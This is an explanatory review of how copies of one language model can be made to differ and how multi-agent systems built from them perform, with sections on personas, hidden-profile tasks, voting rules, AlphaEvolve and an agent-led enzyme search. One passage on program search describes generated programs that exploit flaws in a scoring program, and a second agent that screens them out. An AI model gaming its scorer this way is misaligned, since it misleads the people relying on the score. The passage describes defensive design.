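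Opinion questions have no right answer, so these results don't show whether rewording reduces shared mistakes. The results on Fermi problems suggest that it might, because the answers of all the copies in a run shifted together when the prompt changed. If each copy in a group had its own wording, some of those shifts could cancel when the group averaged its answers. But a new wording can also change the question. For example, if a parent asks three children what a transit system will cost, all three need to include the same items.

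Developers can also train a model to vary its answers. *PRISM* (2026) describes a way to make a model produce variety on demand. The method kept the model's attempts varied during later reinforcement learning on maths and code. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats too much variety as a fault, as well as too little.

### Roles and personas

Roles add skill diversity only if copies with different roles can solve different problems. It isn't enough for their texts to look different.

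Giving a copy a role doesn't make its answers less predictable. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that specified race, sex, age, education, income and political party. When they repeated combinations of persona and question 50 times each, the model gave the same answer every time in 57 per cent of them. Any variety in those cases had to come from differences between personas. Matching the personas to actual respondents did not bring the simulated population closer to the real one.

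Yang and colleagues compared roles with other kinds of variety more directly. They used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on seven tests covering maths, science, medicine, formal logic, common sense and common misconceptions. Groups of 2 to 16 members either voted or debated for four rounds. There were four conditions:

- No diversity: copies of one model with the same prompt.
- Personas only: copies of one model, each with a different persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician.
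- Mixed models only: different models with the same prompt.
- Full diversity: different models with different personas.

For the first two conditions, the researchers ran each model separately and averaged the results. The table shows the figures for voting. The effective number of channels measures how varied the members' reasoning was, here on science questions.

| Condition | Effective channels, science | Accuracy, science | Best accuracy, all seven tests | Members needed to match 16 plain copies |
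|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity | 1.20 | 81.3% | 65.5% | 16 |
| Personas only | 1.35 | 81.5% | 66.0% | 8 |
| Mixed models only | 1.25 | 83.8% | 71.5% | 4 |
| Full diversity | 1.52 | 87.5% | 76.9% | 2 |

Personas made the texts more varied than mixing models did, but hardly improved accuracy. In science debates, they lowered it from 81.6 to 81.0 per cent. Much of the variety they added was probably stylistic.

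Compared with groups of mixed models, groups of copies lack much useful variety, and personas restore little of it. Mixing models raised the best voting accuracy by 6.1 points, while personas alone raised it by 0.5. In debates, the gains were 5.9 and 0.6 points. Personas added about five points to groups that already had mixed models, and it is unclear why they helped copies so much less.

In formal logic, personas did raise the accuracy of votes among Qwen copies by 6 to 12 points, and among Llama copies by 10 to 12 points in groups of four or more. But a persona can help simply by being a better prompt. Two copies of GPT-5-mini got no formal logic questions right with the standard prompt and 36 per cent right with personas. Guessing among four options would get 25 per cent right, so the standard prompt had probably led GPT-5-mini to answer in a form that the researchers' software could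 not read.

#### The theory of effective channels

Yang and colleagues explain their results with a theory about evidence. Let H(Y | X) be the uncertainty about the correct answer Y for someone who has read only the question X. No group can remove more uncertainty than this. An effective channel is one independent source of evidence, and two copies that reason identically count as one channel between them. If each channel has a probability α of revealing any given piece of missing evidence, the uncertainty that remains after K channels is on average at most:

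(1 − α)ᴷ × H(Y | X)

When α is 0.3, one channel leaves at most 70 per cent of the uncertainty, two leave at most 49 per cent and five at most 17 per cent. Sixteen copies that amount to one channel still leave 70 per cent. The theory explains why extra copies soon stop helping, although it assumes the pieces of evidence are independent and equally easy to find.

Nobody can observe K directly, so Yang and colleagues estimate it from the similarity of the members' texts, using the same calculation as the Vendi score. The estimate can therefore count a difference in style as a new channel, and this may have happened with personas. Yang and colleagues recognise this problem and also estimate K separately for members who answered correctly. Group size and type of group explained 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Adding the overall number of channels raised this to 21 per cent, and adding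 the number among correct members raised it to 39 per cent.

Part of that last increase is automatic, because a group with more correct members has more correct texts that can differ. If only one member is correct, the number is always 1.

#### Two diverse members against sixteen copies

The study's best-known result is that two fully diverse members did better than sixteen plain copies, by 67.7 to 65.3 per cent in votes and 67.9 to 65.5 per cent in debates. (Elsewhere the paper gives 72.5 per cent for the same pairs when they voted.)

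The voting result is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks, because neither member of a pair can outvote the other. If a coin toss settles ties, a pair's accuracy equals the average accuracy of its two members, however correlated their mistakes are. Some of the advantage must then come from better individual answers, due to either the personas or the choice of models. The debate result is less open to this objection, since members could correct each other. The best evidence comes from the larger groups, where full diversity reached 76.9 per cent and plain copies never exceeded 65.5 per cent.

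The average over three models is also an easy standard to beat, because a designer would copy the best one. Yang and colleagues compared mixed groups with copies of the best single model on formal logic, using personas in every group. In votes, the mixed groups scored between 1.6 points lower and 4.0 points higher, with one question worth 0.8 points. In debates, they scored between 0.8 points lower and 14.3 points higher. Most of the models were small, so the gap may be different for frontier models.

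### Repeated samples of one strong model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They re-examined a method from *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), in which several models each write a response and another model uses these to write a final one. They replaced the six different models with six samples from the strongest of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares responses with those of GPT-4, the repeated samples won 65.7 per cent of comparisons and the mixture of different models won 59.1 per cent. The original paper's larger mixture, which had an extra layer of models, scored 65.1 per cent, about the same as the repeated samples.

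The models in the mixture were far from equal. WizardLM won 53.1 per cent of comparisons by itself, while the other five won between 25.4 and 43.9 per cent. Gaps in quality can outweigh the benefit of variety. If one model is right 80 per cent of the time and two others are right 65 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 78.7 per cent of the time, even if their mistakes are completely independent. Three copies of the best model that always agree are right 80 per cent of the time. If the two weaker models improve to 70 per cent, the mixed vote rises to 82.6 per cent and beats the three copies.

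Li, Lin and colleagues tested this trade-off with about 70 combinations of models and temperatures on general knowledge, code and maths:

final accuracy = a × average quality + b × variety + constant

An increase of one standard deviation in quality improved the final answer by 2.6 to 4.7 points, and an increase of one standard deviation in variety improved it by 1.4 to 2.8 points. The gain from variety was too small to make up for much weaker members.

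Mixing worked better when the models were about equally good. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each scored about 66 per cent on general knowledge. The final score was 69.0 per cent with six samples from Qwen, 71.3 per cent with six from Llama, and 70.7 per cent with three from each. Another test combined questions from all three subjects, and each of three models was best at one subject. The best mixture scored 60.0 per cent, slightly above the 59.7 per cent for six samples from the best overall model. When the researchers knew the subject in advance and sampled only from the specialist, the score was 62.7 per cent with the same aggregator.

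Yang and colleagues' results are compatible with these results. They compared mixtures with the average of three small models, while Li, Lin and colleagues compared them with the best of six very unequal ones. The method of combining answers also matters. Voting improves on the individual answers only if they contain different mistakes. An aggregator can take a fact from one draft and a clearer explanation from another, even if both come from the same model, but a weak draft can mislead it. The tests differ too, since AlpacaEval rewards a well-written response, while many of Yang and colleagues' tests reward choosing one correct option.

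For a yes-or-no leaf in a task tree, it therefore makes sense to collect votes from different models of similar accuracy. For a long report, several drafts from the best available model may be better. Mixing models also does not protect against flaws they all share, as Ganesh and colleagues found in hiring panels. Models of very different ability may also work together badly. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that on some tasks a strong model paired with a weak one did worse than two weak ones, because the weak model ignored or misread complicated advice.

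### Different documents for different copies

Giving copies different facts is easy, but a group may not use them. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s with hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts every member knows point to a wrong answer and the right answer depends on facts that different members hold. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that groups of people spend much more time on facts every member knows than on facts only one member knows.

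*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one task, four group members must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One member also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading into the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. Only someone with all four facts can see that the routes to West City and East Town are both unsafe, and that people should take the road to North Hill.

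Li, Naito and Shirado first gave three tasks to groups of people and groups of GPT-4.1 copies.

| | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion | Correct when a member had every fact from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| Copies of GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The copies reasoned better than people when they had all the facts, but did worse when the facts were split among them. The shared facts misled almost every copy at first, while one person in eight still chose correctly. A few people who resist the obvious answer can keep a group from settling on it too early, but almost none of the copies resisted it.

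Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of copies averaged 30.1 per cent, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single copy that had every fact. The best groups, running Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1 per cent.

#### Getting the facts onto the table

The copies had more trouble sharing facts than using them. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 copies were right 3.7 per cent of the time after ordinary discussion. This rose to 92.6 per cent when every member had to reveal all its information in its first message. A less drastic procedure reached 80.0 per cent. For two rounds, each member shared one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. Everyone then summarised the evidence and voted. Simply telling members to share everything was less effective, raising accuracy from 23.3 to 46.7 per cent on the original three tasks.

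Larger groups did worse. Accuracy after discussion was 51 per cent in groups of three and 2 per cent in groups of seven, but the groups had different tasks, and most sizes had only a few.

Li, Naito and Shirado also told some members to dissent. With one dissenter among four, accuracy rose from 23 to 49 per cent for GPT-4.1 but fell from 89 to 31 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A dissenter can stop a group from agreeing too soon, but does not help a group that already shares its facts well. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports a similar test, in which members give both a private and a public answer and choose which of their documents to show the group. Discussion helped less when members kept their disagreements private.

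HiddenBench is deliberately difficult. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and the researchers used GPT-4.1 to write most of the tasks and to select those on which isolated copies failed. A city's documents about its transit system will seldom mislead every reader in this way. Still, the tasks show that copies can't be relied on to consider what information the others might have.

#### What a child should report

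In a task tree, each child has to decide what to pass up to its parent. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, compared reports of facts with reports of probabilities. Probabilities are enough if the members' evidence is independent once the true answer is known. The parent can then combine them without counting shared evidence more than once:

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) / (o₀)ⁿ⁻¹

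Here o₁ to oₙ are the odds that the members report, and o₀ is the odds based only on what they all know. If the shared evidence is evenly balanced and three members each report a probability of 70 per cent, the combined odds are (0.7 / 0.3)³, which is a probability of about 93 per cent. Averaging the three reports would give 70 per cent.

In other cases, reporting only probabilities leaves out the information the parent needs. Suppose one copy is told which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another is told which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each copy correctly reports a 50 per cent chance that they match, but the parent needs the types themselves to determine whether they do. In a test with 60 pairs of orders and products, combining probabilities gave the right answer for 44 pairs, and passing on the facts gave it for all 60. Each run used copies of a single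 model, which had either 9 or 27 billion parameters in the main experiments.

Accuracy also improved when the copy holding the information received the question before sending anything. One copy had a table of entries, another knew which entry was relevant, and each message could contain at most 64 tokens. The group was right in 74 of 100 cases when the first copy sent as much of the table as would fit, and in all 100 when it received the question first. Writing the table more compactly removed this advantage for tables of up to 64 entries. With 1,024 entries, a copy that read the complete table gave only 22 correct answers out of 25 until the researchers allowed it more tokens for reasoning.

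These results favour the usual design of a task tree, in which a parent asks a specific question before a child replies. A child with the construction bids for a transit system should report the figures as well as its confidence that the system is worth building. But a parent can't ask for a fact it doesn't know exists, which is the problem in a hidden profile, so the parent should also ask each child for anything unexpected that might change the overall answer.

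Splitting the documents can hurt performance. On HiddenBench, a single copy with all the facts did much better than a group that had to pool them. Splitting makes most sense when the documents are too long for one copy to read well, or when the designer wants several judgements that don't rest on the same evidence. Copies that read different documents may lean towards different options for good reasons, which gives them some prior diversity. But they still use the same methods and would probably misread a given document in the same way.

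| Method | Diversity it can supply | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated draws and higher temperature | Some starting-point diversity | Strong evidence of narrow limits, from many models |
| One list of answers, divided among copies | Starting-point diversity | Good evidence that lists are more varied; effect on shared mistakes untested |
| Meaningless random seed in the prompt | Little or none | Weak; one closely related test |
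| Reworded questions | Starting-point diversity | Moderate for opinions and open-ended answers; little for accuracy |
| Roles and personas | Skill or prior diversity in principle, often mainly style | Mixed; small average gains, mostly in small models |
| Different documents | Information diversity and some prior diversity | Strong if members have to report their facts; poor results in free discussion |
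| Different models, as a yardstick | Skill and prior diversity | Moderate; depends on similar quality and on how the group combines answers |

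## Working systems built from many copies

Copies of one model can usefully differ by reading different documents, and several companies now sell research tools that divide a search among many copies. To get a tool working, developers tend to change several parts of the design at once, and they publish the version that succeeded. Their reports can show that the copies completed a task together, but rarely show which part of the design was responsible.

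### A lead agent and its helpers

In 2025 Anthropic described a research system for its model Claude in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. It consists of agents, here meaning models that repeatedly use tools such as web search until they finish a job. The agents form a task tree with two levels, in which a lead agent plans the research and starts several helpers that search at the same time and report back to it.

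On Anthropic's internal test, a system in which Claude Opus 4 led helpers running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2 per cent better than a single Opus 4 agent. The helpers were copies of each other but not of the lead agent. One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched one step at a time and failed, while the lead agent divided the work among its helpers and got the right answer.

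Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. Each helper has its own window, so together the helpers can read far more than the lead could alone. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic describes search as a kind of compression, in which helpers explore different aspects of a question and pass on only the most important parts. The helpers have information diversity because their subquestions lead them to different pages.

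This benefit is easy to confuse with the benefit of doing more work. For example, if a question covers 60 companies and each helper can look up only 12, five helpers can cover all 60 between them.

| Instructions to the five helpers | Companies covered |
|---|---|
| Same list, and everyone starts at the top | 12 |
| Same list, and each picks 12 at random | about 40 |
| A separate list of 12 for each | 60 |

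The helpers do the same amount of work in every row, so the differences come entirely from how the lead divides it. Copies with the same instructions are likely to be near the top row, as the copies in Wildcat Wells were. But one agent with five times the budget could also look up all 60 companies if its context window didn't fill up first. The helpers save time and context space compared with that agent, but they don't learn anything it couldn't have learned.

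Anthropic's comparison does not separate the two benefits. Its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many. If these ratios held in the internal test, the system with helpers used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

Anthropic attributes most of the gain to the extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95 per cent. This analysis can't fully separate the benefit of extra tokens from that of information diversity either, since dividing up a question is one way of spending more tokens on it. Still, the 90.2 per cent gain does not measure the benefit of information diversity.

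Newer systems have the same basic structure. Anthropic's Claude Science, a 2026 product for laboratories, has a coordinating agent that starts specialist helpers, according to R&D World. It also has a reviewer that checks citations and calculations before anyone sees the results. These are sensible things to check because a reviewer can look up a citation or redo a calculation without relying on its own opinion.

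### Helpers that differ when they should agree

Variety among helpers is no use if it comes from careless searching. In a 2026 article for Anthropic, Laura Luebbert describes a test in which AI agents answered 120 requests for records from a public database of virus sequences. One request was for Ebola sequences from people in Africa in early 2014, with several conditions on length and quality. The correct result had 266 sequences, but three runs of Claude Sonnet 4 with the same prompt returned 106, 15 and 5.

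These copies gave different answers, but all three runs shared the error of missing most of the records. Pooling the results wouldn't have solved the problem. Even if every sequence was correct and no two runs returned the same one, the three together would have found only 126, or 47 per cent. The gaps also changed Luebbert and her colleagues' estimate of when the outbreak began. The full set of records gave an estimate of January 2014, while one of the incomplete sets gave 1922.

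The researchers then gave the agents a program that retrieves records in a fixed way. Accuracy, which had ranged from 16.9 to 91.3 per cent across six systems, rose above 90 per cent for all six, and most of the variation between runs disappeared. Luebbert concludes that models should be creative when proposing hypotheses, but that the retrieval they rely on should be predictable. The same division would suit a task tree. A designer might want five different plans for assessing a transit system, but all five should use the same passenger figures.

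### A million steps without a mistake

Copies can also work on a problem where variety has almost no value. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, or 1,048,575 moves with 20. A model that got 99.9 per cent of those moves right would make about a thousand mistakes.

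*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completed more than a million steps of a disk-moving puzzle without a mistake, with each agent handling a single step. *LEAD* (2026), which studies the same puzzle, explains that when a task is split this way, a model receives only the current position of the disks and returns one move and the resulting position. Earlier reasoning therefore can't clutter its context or mislead it. But a model given a wrong position has no history to check it against, so every step has to be right.

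#### The voting rule

To make each step reliable, Meyerson and colleagues had several agents answer it and used a rule they call first-to-ahead-by-k voting. The system keeps collecting answers until one has k more votes than any other, so disputed steps take more votes than easy ones.

The rule works like a gambling game that ends when one player is k points ahead. If a copy gives the correct answer with probability p, and all wrong copies give the same wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability:

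1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle, using a made-up accuracy of 99 per cent per answer and assuming that copies make errors independently.

| Required lead (k) | Average votes per step | Expected number of wrong steps | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 34% |
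| 4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes mistakes about 99 times rarer, so a chain 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger. This is why a few votes per step are enough for a very long chain.

#### Discarding suspect answers

Meyerson and colleagues also discard answers that show general signs of trouble before they count the votes, a step they call red-flagging. A designer might, for example, discard any reply that ignores the requested format, on the theory that such a reply is probably wrong about the disks too.

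Discarding replies that show a warning sign can save a lot of voting. Suppose one reply in ten has a warning sign, half of those are wrong, and only 1 per cent of the other replies are wrong. If all the replies count, 5.9 per cent of the votes are wrong, and the system needs a lead of seven votes to have about a 99 per cent chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. If it discards the suspect replies, a lead of four is enough, and the number of replies needed per step falls from about 7.9 to 4.5, including the discarded ones.

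Discarding works only if errors leave visible signs. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most copies make, however large the required lead. If copies gave the same wrong move 60 per cent of the time at each of just ten positions in the puzzle, a system requiring a lead of four votes would have about a 1 in 67 million chance of choosing the right move at all ten. The perfect run is therefore good evidence that the copies shared hardly any such mistakes on this puzzle, but not that they share few on other tasks.

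#### Why the puzzle needs no exploration

There is only one shortest solution, so each position along it has one correct move, and a simple known procedure gives that move. A copy that tries something original makes a mistake. The copies' similarity is an advantage because they need to agree on an answer that most of them can already find.

The puzzle also avoids the trouble that people had in Ought's experiment with short programming turns. In Towers of Hanoi, the positions of the disks contain all the information the next copy needs, so it doesn't have to catch up on earlier moves. Few problems have such a complete and compact summary of the work so far.

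Meyerson and colleagues also knew how to split the task before they started. Their result shows that copies can carry out a good split very reliably, but not whether the copies could have found that split themselves.

### Program search on separate islands

Exploration matters much more to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies it to mathematical problems and describes it as imitating natural selection. The system stores a population of programs. A language model writes variations of some of the better ones, and another program, usually supplied by the user, scores the results.

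A person sets up the search. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, the setup consists of instructions, a starting program and the scoring code. Only the highest-ranked programs that give correct results go back into the database.

A search like this can settle too early on variants of one decent program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) says that AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, adopted islands to address this. Each island is a separate population with its own search, and the best programs occasionally move between islands. AlphaEvolve took the idea partly from FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the published description of AlphaEvolve gives few details of how its islands work,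 so the open-source versions are a better guide.

#### A sparse network of stored programs

Islands with limited exchange form a sparse network whose members are collections of programs, not agents. The same model can write the new programs for every island. It needs no memory or special character, because the islands differ in the programs that the system puts in the model's prompt. This arrangement is very close to Lazer and Friedman's slow networks of identical agents with different solutions.

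*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) gives typical settings for a related system, DeepEvolve. The system keeps up to 25 programs on five islands, and every 25 rounds each island's best program goes to the neighbouring islands. If the islands form a ring, an excellent program reaches two of the other four at the next exchange and the remaining two at the one after that. The last two islands therefore have between 25 and 50 rounds to produce different programs before it arrives.

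*RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better ways to rank search results, slows the spread further by letting each program move only once. After that, only its descendants can carry an idea to more distant islands.

Within each island, *RankEvolve* uses MAP-Elites to keep unusual programs. This method sorts programs into a grid by their length and how much their text differs from the other programs, then keeps the best one in each cell. A short program that scores 60 can therefore stay in the grid alongside a long one that scores 80. If the system kept only the highest scorers, it would soon lose the short program and any later programs that might have been developed from it.

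Storage makes up for one weakness of copies. An idea that a model proposes only 1 per cent of the time will almost never win a vote, but it has a 99 per cent chance of turning up at least once in 500 attempts. The system then only has to recognise it and keep it. Storage doesn't help with ideas the model never proposes. The grid may also save the wrong things, because two programs can have very different text but use the same method.

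#### How much exchange is best

*CodeEvolve* (2025) tests what these parts contribute. Its open-source system needed some movement of programs between islands to produce its best results, but too much movement made the results worse because the programs became more alike. When a simpler rule replaced MAP-Elites, the system no longer surpassed AlphaEvolve's results. Under that rule, a full population accepted a new program only if it scored better than the population's worst member.

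This is better evidence about communication than the accounts of Anthropic's research tool or the million-step puzzle, because *CodeEvolve* varied the communication within one system. The result also fits the pattern the simulations predict, with moderate contact doing better than either extreme. But it comes from only one system, working on problems where software can score every attempt.

#### When the scoring program is wrong

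The method depends entirely on that score, and a long search is likely to produce programs that exploit flaws in it. If one new program in 10,000 does so, a search that writes 20,000 programs has about an 86 per cent chance of writing at least one. That program might get the highest score and then spread from island to island.

For this reason, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* has a second agent that looks for such programs and rejects them before they reach the database. If both agents run the same model, they may share some blind spots. Islands slow the spread of bad programs as well as good ones, which at least gives someone more time to notice the bad ones.

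### Nearly a thousand agents reading DNA

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger search by copies of one model. Its biologists were looking for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the team gave Claude Mythos 5 one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went.

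The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 215.6 million tokens in 949 sessions, or about 227,000 per session. The agents gathered around 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with them, and sent 19 reports to people. One report described an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits next to a long series of evenly spaced repeats, somewhat like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes.

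#### What the copies contributed

The agents had large-scale information diversity, because different sessions could examine different stretches of DNA, but they don't seem to have needed different skills. In their preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues trace the find to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. Every copy has those signals, so many of the other copies would probably have detected the repeats if they had read the same passage. Likewise, if Mythos 5 lacks such signals for some other kind of pattern, all 949 sessions could have missed it.

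The find also began with an observation that nobody had asked for. An agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme remarked that it could see a repeat pattern, then counted the repeats and searched the literature. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary software for such surveys sorts its results by features chosen in advance and misses anything else. A task tree would have the same weakness if its members answered only the question they received. Being free to open a new task gave these agents a way to report the unexpected pattern.

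Nobody ran the search again with a single agent, or with agents that all started from the same material, so the report can't show how much the division of labour added. It also describes one find out of 19 reports, and the team had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or what it does.

#### How much people guided the search

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists disputed this within days. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched his team's work and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos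 virus* (2026) reports that researchers who dispute the announcement say they have studied these structures since 2022.

Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Anthropic denies this, but Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway.

Other critics questioned whether this was a discovery at all. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* also describes a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington, who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that working out what it does is the real achievement. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) explains that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims that Claude was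 the first to connect it with the repeats and a neighbouring gene. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, found that connection intriguing enough to deserve more work.

How much people guided the search matters more than who found the pattern first when judging what copies can do together. If Mestre's team had already found the same pattern, it is more likely to be real, but the amount of guidance affects what the search is evidence for. Even by Anthropic's account, people made the decisions at the top of the tree by choosing the family of enzymes and the database. The agents decided how to get through the material and what to report. If people also pointed them towards promising regions, the search is mainly evidence that copies can read a lot of DNA quickly and notice something odd.

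### What the successes have in common

All of these systems work without copies that have different methods or beliefs. Each system either gives its copies different things to work on or has a task for which similar copies are good enough.

| System | Why the copies don't just repeat each other | How good answers stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research tool | Each helper has its own subquestion | The lead compares reports, and sources can confirm facts |
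| Towers of Hanoi | Each step has its own position; within a step, repetition is welcome | One correct move, which most copies find |
| AlphaEvolve and similar systems | The database stores different programs on separate islands | A program scores every attempt |
| DNA search | Agents examine different stretches of DNA | A reviewing agent, then people and laboratory tests |

Only the island systems rely on slow communication to preserve alternatives, and they can tolerate the delay because a reliable score will eventually show which one is best. The others mostly keep copies apart because each copy has its own piece of the work to finish.

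People also did much of the top-level splitting when they chose the steps of the puzzle, the starting program or the family of enzymes. Anthropic's research tool left the split to a model, but a question about a list of companies is easy to split by company. A plan for assessing a transit system is harder to split. A designer could divide the documents among helpers and store several competing plans on separate islands, but would still lack a reliable way to score the plans.
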